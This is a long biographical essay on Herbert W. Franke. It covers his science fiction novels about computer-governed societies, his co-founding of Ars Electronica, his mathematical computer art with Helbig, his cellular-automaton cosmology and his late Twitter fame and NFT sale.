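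*Ypsilon Minus* (1976) depicts a more ordinary bureaucracy. The state sorts people into classes from A down to Y minus, a grade that nobody can explain and everybody associates with being eliminated. Benedikt Erman checks and updates citizens' files for the central computer, until it orders him to investigate himself. He finds a three-year gap in his record and discovers through forbidden channels that he once organised a resistance group whose leaders the state caught and "reprogrammed". Erman gradually recovers his old skill as a programmer and sets out to find missing documents that describe the whole structure of the computer system and could be used to dismantle it.

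Franke inserts official decrees between the chapters, so the reader reads the rules of repression in the state's own language. Under some of these rules, recreation is compulsory and scheduled, so Esselborn counts the book among those that combine dictatorship with paternal care.

In *Der Elfenbeinturm* (The Ivory Tower, 1965), a giant computer called Omnivac governs an overcrowded world mainly by meeting people's basic needs and relieving them of responsibility. They have become so dependent that a group of rebels cannot interest them in freedom. Overthrowing the computers would only put human dictators in their place. The rebels' reliance on blind obedience is also a weakness. They flee into space, fight among themselves and fail to found a colony. The survivors finally accept an offer from an alien civilisation that requires them to give up their bodies and memories.

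Franke set the two methods side by side in *Zone Null* (1970). Centuries after a nuclear war, the "Free World" sends an expedition into enemy territory that has been cut off since. The few inhabitants live in sealed buildings, where all their needs are met and they are constantly entertained. Their scientists carry out grotesque genetic experiments to provide new attractions. Daniel, one of the invaders, starts to doubt that technical progress makes sense as an ultimate goal. When he gets home, his superiors lock him up because he has learned too much, and they prepare to annex the zone for its technology. Kirkus Reviews (1974) asked which side was more repressive, the computerised order or the apparent military dictatorship. Franke doesn't answer that question or reveal what happens to Daniel.

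Franke's late novel *Sphinx_2* (2004) is about the development of an overpowering artificial intelligence. Esselborn places it among the books that combine care with rule by anonymous people. In *Flucht zum Mars* (Escape to Mars, 2007), an artificial intelligence called Barbie Brain runs a centralised dictatorship in the 23rd century. Most of the eight people on an expedition to Mars are citizens whom the state considers unreliable, and their journey is broadcast live as a reality show.

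Esselborn finds that characters in the novels of the 1960s have little hope except escape, while in later ones resistance has a chance. *Die Glasfalle* (The Glass Trap, 1962) is a partial exception. Its rebel cannot bring himself to kill the dictator because he believes life is impossible without a leader, but the doubts he spreads weaken the regime, and the colony eventually changes.

### Is the machine to blame?

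Franke did not regard these books as forecasts. The foundation says he believed the future was unpredictable because real chance exists in the universe. In a 1972 essay, he described science fiction as a concrete model in which a writer works out what would happen if people took certain measures. He was most interested in conflicts between technology and society. He told Kent that he deliberately exaggerated present dangers, hoping that readers would shape the future instead of letting it happen.

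He also told Kent that new technologies are value-neutral to begin with. When Kent asked why he thought so, when so much today suggests otherwise, Franke answered that humans abuse technology and that the technology itself is not to blame. He didn't elaborate, so readers have to look for the rest of his argument in the novels.

In three of Franke's novels, it matters a great deal who is in charge of the technology. The dictator in *Die Glasfalle* is both commander and doctor of a spaceship full of survivors from a nuclear war. He drugs his men so that they think they are soldiers holding off a nonexistent enemy. In *Sirius Transit* (1979), a company sells passage to an unspoilt planet and deceives its customers with perfect illusions. In *Ypsilon Minus*, Erman's programming skill could serve the state or bring it down.

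The novels about provision are harder to reconcile with what he told Kent. The machines in *The Orchid Cage* look after their builders faithfully, and no tyrant profits from the result. In *Der Elfenbeinturm*, new rulers would leave people no freer than before. Franke could have replied that users abuse the technology by handing over too much. But if every use that ends badly counts as abuse, no case could disprove his claim. Campoamor Stursberg credits Franke with understanding that technical advances have a point of no return, after which dependence is complete. A society could reach that point through many small decisions that each looked sensible, and it would then be odd to call the technology neutral.

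Esselborn's reading of *The Orchid Cage* is even further from neutrality, since he blames automation. In *Sphinx_2*, too, he sees an artificial intelligence that develops on its own into a threatening singularity that outgrows human control. Franke did not settle on this view, though. In *Flucht zum Mars*, an artificial intelligence governs Earth, but the murderer is the human leader of the expedition, who kills three of the crew after they find a store of palladium.

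In old age he was more hopeful about virtual worlds than his early novels would suggest. He asked Meier whether a constructed world has to be second best, and whether reality is really lost when another reality emerges. He hoped that social networks might grow into worlds where people formed closer communities and cared more about each other's interests than they do in the individualistic West. He also thought such worlds would give dictators new ways to manipulate people, and he still feared perfect surveillance, which he had learned to expect as a youth under National Socialism. He told Kent that society would need to be mature to cope. He offered no test for telling a good constructed world from that of the motionless builders in *The Orchid Cage*, who would presumably have said they were satisfied with their reality.

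### Was he the first?

Franke told Kent that *Der grüne Komet* was the first German-language science fiction after the Second World War. This cannot be right even on his own account, because *Neue Wege* had already printed his stories. Jünger's *The Glass Bees*, which García classes as science fiction, also came out three years before it. SF Encyclopedia describes an older German tradition of technical future novels from between the wars, and says that the name "science fiction" began to replace "future novel" in the early 1950s.

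Esselborn argues, more narrowly and more plausibly, that Franke spread American-style science fiction as an editor while continuing a German tradition of reflective novels about society. In his view, Franke thus helped to replace the older books in the style of Hans Dominik, a popular author of engineering adventures.

Franke did not invent virtual worlds or the machine that meets all human needs, but he wrote about them early and was unusual in combining them with cybernetics. Esselborn also says that he discovered virtual worlds long before William Gibson, the novelist who made the word "cyberspace" famous in the 1980s, and Franke's two novels of 1961 did appear about twenty years before Gibson's work. They also precede Daniel Galouye's *Simulacron-3* (1964), which *The Orchid Cage* foreshadows, according to the review site The Bedlam Files. But Esselborn notes that the Polish writer Stanisław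 Lem was discussing virtuality at the same time as Franke. In 1935 the American Stanley Weinbaum had already imagined goggles that put the wearer inside a story, with taste, smell and touch. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in separate cells while a machine meets all their needs.

### Critics and prizes

Franke seems to have been much better at inventing situations than people. The usual complaint about his fiction is that it is dry. SF Encyclopedia refers to the "somewhat dry manner" of *The Orchid Cage*, and The Bedlam Files calls the book an amazing feat of imagination but finds it weak in atmosphere and characterisation. Unapologetic Reviews' *The Orchid Cage by Herbert W. Franke* (2025) is harsher. The reviewer found the book slow and nearly gave up because of Katia, whom they saw as a frightened stereotype who contributes nothing. They had abandoned a Hungarian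 translation as a child and forgotten the title and author, but remembered the ruined city and the explorers in their new bodies for some thirty years.

Franke's defenders consider his plain style a choice. Esselborn says that Franke put events and their social meaning ahead of emotion. Campoamor Stursberg goes further and thinks the short sentences, acronyms and technical terms echo how people are losing the ability to talk to each other. He also calls Franke very exacting about language, which is hard to believe because Franke usually let his first dictated draft stand.

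Only three of the novels appeared in English in his lifetime: *The Orchid Cage* in 1973, and *The Mind Net* and *Zone Null* in 1974. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Book Review* recently gave *Zone Null* four out of five. The novels did better in the Eastern Bloc, where editions appeared during the Cold War and András Rajnai directed a Hungarian film of *The Orchid Cage* in 1976. The 2024 Springer edition is a new translation, with a foreword by the German science fiction writer Dietmar Dath. Much of the recent criticism comes from Esselborn, who co-edits the collected works and was a friend of Franke's, so his high opinion should be treated with some caution.

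The German prizes went to later novels than the ones discussed most here:

| Novel | Prize |
|---|---|
| *Die Kälte des Weltraums* (The Coldness of Space, 1984), on the Nazi period and the Cold War | Prize of the Science Fiction Club Deutschland (SFCD); Kurd Laßwitz Prize |
| *Endzeit* (End Time, 1985), on ecological catastrophe | Kurd Laßwitz Prize |
| *Zentrum der Milchstraße* (Centre of the Milky Way, 1990), on the laws of nature | SFCD prize |
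| *Auf der Spur des Engels* (On the Trail of the Angel, 2006), on new technology in the near future | Kurd Laßwitz Prize |

The early novels are not on the list because neither prize existed when Goldmann published them. Franke also won Kurd Laßwitz Prizes for short stories, and in the 1980s the city of Wetzlar gave him its prize for fantastic literature. The European Science Fiction Society named him European Grand Master in 2016 for his work as a whole, and he received a Kurd Laßwitz Prize for lifetime achievement in 2017.

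## What was his part in founding Ars Electronica, and what did he do afterwards?

Franke promoted other people's computer art as well as his own. In the 1970s he worked with the Goethe-Institut, which presents German culture abroad, on *Wege zur Computerkunst* (Ways to Computer Art), a travelling exhibition that the foundation art meets science calls the first major overview of digital art. Meier's interview links the show with 200 cities, which is much more plausible than the foundation's figure of more than 200 countries, because the world had only about 150 independent states at the time.

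He also built a collection of computer graphics that covers about fifty years and includes his own work and that of artists from several countries. The historical part went to the Kunsthalle Bremen, an art museum in northern Germany, which first showed it in 2007, the year he turned 80.

### Four founders in Linz

Ars Electronica began as an addition to a classical music festival in Linz, Austria, named after the composer Anton Bruckner. The idea came from the electronic musician Hubert Bognermayr rather than Franke. Hannes Leopoldseder, who ran the regional studio of the public broadcaster ORF, described its origins in a 1989 account reprinted by Ars Electronica (2021). After a success with a rock mass at the 1978 Bruckner festival, Bognermayr proposed a symposium on electronic music and video art. He brought together the ORF and the company behind the city's concert hall, and the partners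 expanded the symposium into a festival.

Leopoldseder then looked for experts on microelectronics and art. According to Stocker (2022), the festival's artistic director, two of Franke's books fascinated Leopoldseder so much that the two men soon met. Stocker doesn't name the books. He also mentions *Ars ex Machina*, an exhibition that Franke planned for the Künstlerhaus in Vienna but never realised. Its title resembles "Ars Electronica", so Franke may have brought ideas from the exhibition to Linz, but this is a guess because Stocker gives no details or date.

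Ars Electronica's *Historischer Überblick*, a later history of the festival, credits Franke mainly with the theoretical concept. Bognermayr contributed a working musician's ideas about the content, and Leopoldseder probably had the most forward-looking ideas. Leopoldseder's studio also gave the festival radio, television and technical equipment. The fourth founder, Ulli A. Rützel, was a music producer from Hamburg, and neither history explains his specific contribution. Leopoldseder wrote that Franke guaranteed the scientific basis. "Co-founder" is therefore a fair description, though the foundation also calls him crucial to the festival's success.

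The festival opened on 18 September 1979 with Bruckner's Eighth Symphony in a park by the Danube. About 100,000 people came, ten times as many as the organisers had expected.

### Growth without limits

Franke wrote both introductory texts in the catalogue. In the shorter one, Ars Electronica's *Einführung* (1979), he complained that festivals for great innovators often become rigid traditions. He thought people would honour Bruckner better by taking up the artistic innovations of their own time. He also wanted the speakers to address the general public, because in a democracy the people a technology affects should take part in discussing it.

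In the longer text, Ars Electronica's *Einleitung* (1979), Franke mainly responds to the pessimism of the 1970s, when "limits to growth" had become a slogan. He accepted such limits for what he called energetic technology, which handles material goods and uses a lot of energy. Informational technology stores, spreads, processes and creates information. Because people can create and destroy information, unlike energy, he concluded that education and art have no material limits. He called electronics a "soft" technology because it achieves more and more with less and less material. He also used this argument against anyone who wanted to keep at least art free of technology.

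The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because information has to be stored on something and computers run on electricity. Each operation uses far less electricity than it did in 1979, but people now run so many more that the total is no longer negligible. Franke also blamed overpopulation for practically all environmental damage. He said this was easy to prove but gave little evidence.

He was more convincing about timing. Societies had adopted technologies without much thought, he wrote, and had argued about the side effects only once the systems were firmly in place. He hoped that this time the discussion would start while people could still intervene. Stocker thinks that replacing "electronics" with "artificial intelligence" would bring the text up to date, which is true of this passage.

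Franke was surprisingly relaxed about mass media, given that the characters in his novel *Zone Null* live on constant entertainment. When some viewers asked broadcasters to end their programmes at eleven so that they could get enough sleep, he answered that they had misunderstood the system. He argued that people in democracies had plenty of information available, and that the media were not at fault if people made too little use of it.

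He stayed involved for at least another decade. For the 1980 festival he wrote *Elektronische Mittel der visuellen Gestaltung* (Franke, 1980), which described how the screen was displacing paper as the main medium of visual information. The festival started a computer art competition, the Prix Ars Electronica, in 1987, and Ars Electronica's web archive lists jury statements on graphics and animation under his name for each of the competition's first four years.

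### Saturdays at the aerospace centre

In 1979 Franke also met Ernst Triendl, a mathematician who headed an institute at the German aerospace centre in Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich. The institute had its own computer for evaluating satellite images. Triendl took a thinking break on his office couch every afternoon, and nobody could disturb him then. Franke suspected that this eccentricity made him open to the idea of mathematics as a key to art. They were soon discussing the aesthetic potential of Fourier transforms.

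A Fourier transform breaks a signal down into simple waves and gives the strength of each one. Applied to the sound of a chord, it recovers the separate notes. For a row of N brightness values f(0), f(1), …, f(N − 1), the formula for wave number k is

F(k) = Σ f(n) e^(−2πikn/N)

with the sum taken over all the pixels. Take four pixels that alternate between white and black: 1, 0, 1, 0. The result is 2, 0, 2, 0. The first 2 is the total brightness, the second belongs to the fastest possible alternation, and the other two waves are absent. A single white pixel, 1, 0, 0, 0, gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so every wave is equally strong.

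In a two-dimensional picture, the waves are stripes of every width and direction. Engineers can clean a noisy satellite image by transforming it, weakening the waves that are mostly noise, and transforming it back. Franke and Triendl instead wanted to see what the transforms themselves looked like. People usually display a transform by plotting a point for each wave, with a shade or colour that shows the wave's strength. A small white square, for example, becomes a cross of bright patches that fade towards the edges, and few people would guess that it came from a square.

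Triendl was busy running an institute, so he introduced Franke to Horst Helbig, a physicist and computer scientist who had played a major part in developing the institute's image software. Staff could use the computer privately at weekends but rarely did. For fifteen years, Franke and Helbig met there every second Saturday, in an otherwise deserted building, to experiment with mathematical formulas.

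The series, *Math Art* (1980–1995), ended only because the centre replaced its home-built computer with an American system. The centre offered Franke the old machine, but it needed an entire air-conditioned room, which he didn't have. The Siemens Museum in Munich had shown enlargements of some of the pictures in the 1980s, and a book followed in 1988. Franke valued the series because it traced art back to pure mathematics. Helbig, who knew the software in detail, surely deserves a good share of the credit.

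### The universe as a program

Franke began to write his own programs in 1980, on an early Apple computer. In the 1990s he began using Mathematica, Stephen Wolfram's mathematical software, to experiment with cellular automata. By then he wanted to go beyond making pictures and model how the universe develops.

In *Das P-Prinzip* (The P-Principle, 1995), where P stands for program, Franke built on the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse's 1969 proposal that space itself might be a system of tiny elementary computers. He argued that physicists should look for a program rather than a world formula, because a program needs starting values as well as rules and would therefore also cover the initial state of the universe. In a passage that Esselborn quotes in Wylutzki and Kettlitz's yearbook, Franke added that the world behaves as if its program aimed to produce dynamic and complex systems.

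A cellular automaton shows how much a very short program can do. Take a row of cells and a single rule: a cell will be black in the next row if exactly one of its two neighbours is black now. Starting from one black cell, the first five rows are

```
□□□□■□□□□
□□□■□■□□□
□□■□□□■□□
□■□■□■□■□
■□□□□□□□■
```

Further rows build up a large triangle made of smaller triangles, although nothing in the rule refers to triangles.

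Franke, in *Cellular Automata*, a book chapter of 2013, compared such programs with physics. The rule is the same in every row and at every place, as physicists assume the laws of nature are. A cell affects only its neighbours, so an influence spreads by at most one cell per step, much as nothing travels faster than light. One difference from classical mechanics is that most automata cannot run backwards. Under the rule above, an all-black row and an all-white row both lead to an all-white row, and nobody could tell afterwards which of them came first. Franke cited a remedy from the American computer scientist Ed Fredkin, in which each new row z depends on the two before it:

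z(t) = f(t − 1) − z(t − 2)

Here f(t − 1) is the result of applying an ordinary rule to the previous row. If the two z terms are swapped, the same formula calculates the past. Two successive rows contain information about change, as position and speed together do in mechanics.

Franke argued that if mathematics can describe the physical world at all, an automaton must be able to model it step by step. That inference is open to question, because physicists usually treat space and time as continuous, and quantum experiments show correlations between distant particles that are hard to explain if everything acts only on its neighbours. The idea does have serious supporters. Krauss, in *Is there a choreography of the dancing spirit*, mentions the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, who published a cellular-automaton interpretation of quantum mechanics in 2016. Unlike Franke's version, 't Hooft's is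 deterministic. Franke himself said that identifying the universe with an automaton was, for the time being, no more than speculation.

### Real chance from a number generator

Franke had believed since his student days that quantum physics brings real chance into the world, meaning events that nothing in the past has fixed. He found that automata with unchanging rules tended to freeze or repeat themselves, so he made the program alter a few randomly chosen cells. Suppose it turns the middle cell of the third row above black. The pattern then continues differently:

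```
□□■□■□■□□
□■□□□□□■□
■□■□□□■□■
```

Some automata in his experiments soon returned to their old pattern after a disturbance, while others ran out of control after even the slightest one. He also found settings between these extremes at which the growth and destruction of structures balanced. He concluded that a universe would need a little randomness to guarantee that structures kept forming forever.

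The difficulty is that he described adding randomness with a few lines of "randomizer" code, and such code is normally deterministic. A simple generator, for example, might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 1, it produces 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on. The numbers look haphazard but are the same every time. An automaton with a generator like this is still deterministic. His pictures are evidence that irregular disturbances keep a pattern varied, but not that the disturbances have to be truly random.

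Franke could have replied that the generator only stood in for quantum events. That seems a reasonable defence of the experiments, but it means the automata add no support to his belief in real chance, which still rests on quantum physics. He could also have pointed out that a generator with limited memory must eventually repeat itself, which real chance need not do.

In 2013 he conceded part of the problem. He wrote that a fully deterministic world might show the same variety as ours, and that nobody could ever be sure it would not turn rigid or dissolve into chaos. He found such a world philosophically unsatisfying but admitted that we don't get to choose. *Personal Computer*, from art meets science, also accepts that science cannot currently settle whether real chance exists.

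Päch told Meier, in *Susanne Päch on Her Life with Herbert W. Franke*, that scientists never noticed the book because it had not appeared in English. That can't be the whole explanation, since many physicists read German. In *Is the Universe a Computer System?*, art meets science announces the book's first English translation.

### Z-Galaxy and the honours

Franke had written about virtual worlds for over forty years before he built one. Derrick Woodham, an art professor in Cincinnati, was setting up a sculpture park with students on Active Worlds, an online 3D platform, and asked Franke for a virtual sculpture. In 2005 Franke and Päch acquired land on the platform. They named it Z-Galaxy after Zuse, whom Franke had known, and opened it in 2008 with an exhibition that Franke curated.

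He preferred Active Worlds to the better-known Second Life because it let him import his own objects, while Second Life, he said, offered only ready-made parts. He made the buildings and even the plants from mathematical formulas, though Päch thinks hardly anyone noticed. Visitors could see work by him and his artist friends in halls and on open ground. He told Meier that designing such a world in his head had been much easier. Z-Galaxy is no longer accessible, but the foundation hopes to reconstruct it.

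In 2010 ZKM in Karlsruhe gave Franke a large solo exhibition, *Wanderer between the Worlds*, the first to present his work as a scientist, artist and novelist together. He donated his archive to ZKM in 2017. Its folders and boxes fill 30 metres of shelving because he kept nearly everything, including papers from the industrial consulting that had helped support him.

Franke received honours from all the groups he had once kept apart. Austria gave him the title of professor in 1980 and its Cross of Honour for Science and Art, First Class, in 2007. ZKM also lists a 1992 prize for technology journalism, a 2002 prize for cave research and honorary membership of the Computer Arts Society in London. The Zuse Institute Berlin made him a senior fellow in 2008 or 2009, depending on the source, and the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design awarded him an honorary doctorate in 2018. Upper Austria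 gave him its Cultural Medal in Gold in 2022.

### Famous at 94

In spring 2022 the Francisco Carolinum, a museum in Linz, showed seventy years of his work in the retrospective *Visionary*. Meier had told him that he was a legend to people on the internet. He didn't believe it, so she suggested that he join Twitter and see for himself. He joined on 8 March with Päch's help, and 10,000 people followed him within 24 hours according to art meets science (2022), or 48 according to Meier. His first tweet received more than 15,000 likes.

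Many of these followers made or collected NFTs. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a unique record on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. It shows who owns the token and usually points to a digital file, such as a picture. The buyer gets a traceable claim to ownership, but anyone can still copy the picture. In June Franke offered 100 *Math Art* images from 1980 to 1988 as NFTs. They sold out in 30 seconds, raising money for the planned foundation.

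Franke told Kent that he knew almost nothing about the NFT world. He was amazed by the interest but regretted that the public debate was about prices and hardly ever about quality. In his day nobody had talked about computer art, which he thought was perhaps just as well, because critics who did get involved usually attacked it. His own sale was bound to make news for its prices too, though he had never made art for the money.

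He died on 16 July 2022, aged 95, at his house in Egling, south of Munich.

The foundation took shape after his death, under Päch. About seventy artists contributed to a tribute that September, and their donations paid for digitising his manuscripts at ZKM. In July 2024 the foundation brought about sixty guests to Berlin for the Generative Art Summit, a four-day meeting of computer art pioneers and younger artists. It has since helped fund the dating laboratory in Innsbruck and is preparing events for his centenary in 2027.

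Päch and the foundation also gave around 250 of his works to the Museum Folkwang in Essen, where the exhibition *Herbert W. Franke / Gottfried Jäger. Art and Construction* runs from 16 October 2026 to 10 January 2027. Artdaily's *Museum Folkwang pairs Herbert W. Franke and Gottfried Jäger in dialogue* (2026) reports that just over half of the donated works are on display. Jäger, a photographer, discovered Franke's first art book as a student in the late 1950s, and it became an important source for his own generative photographs.
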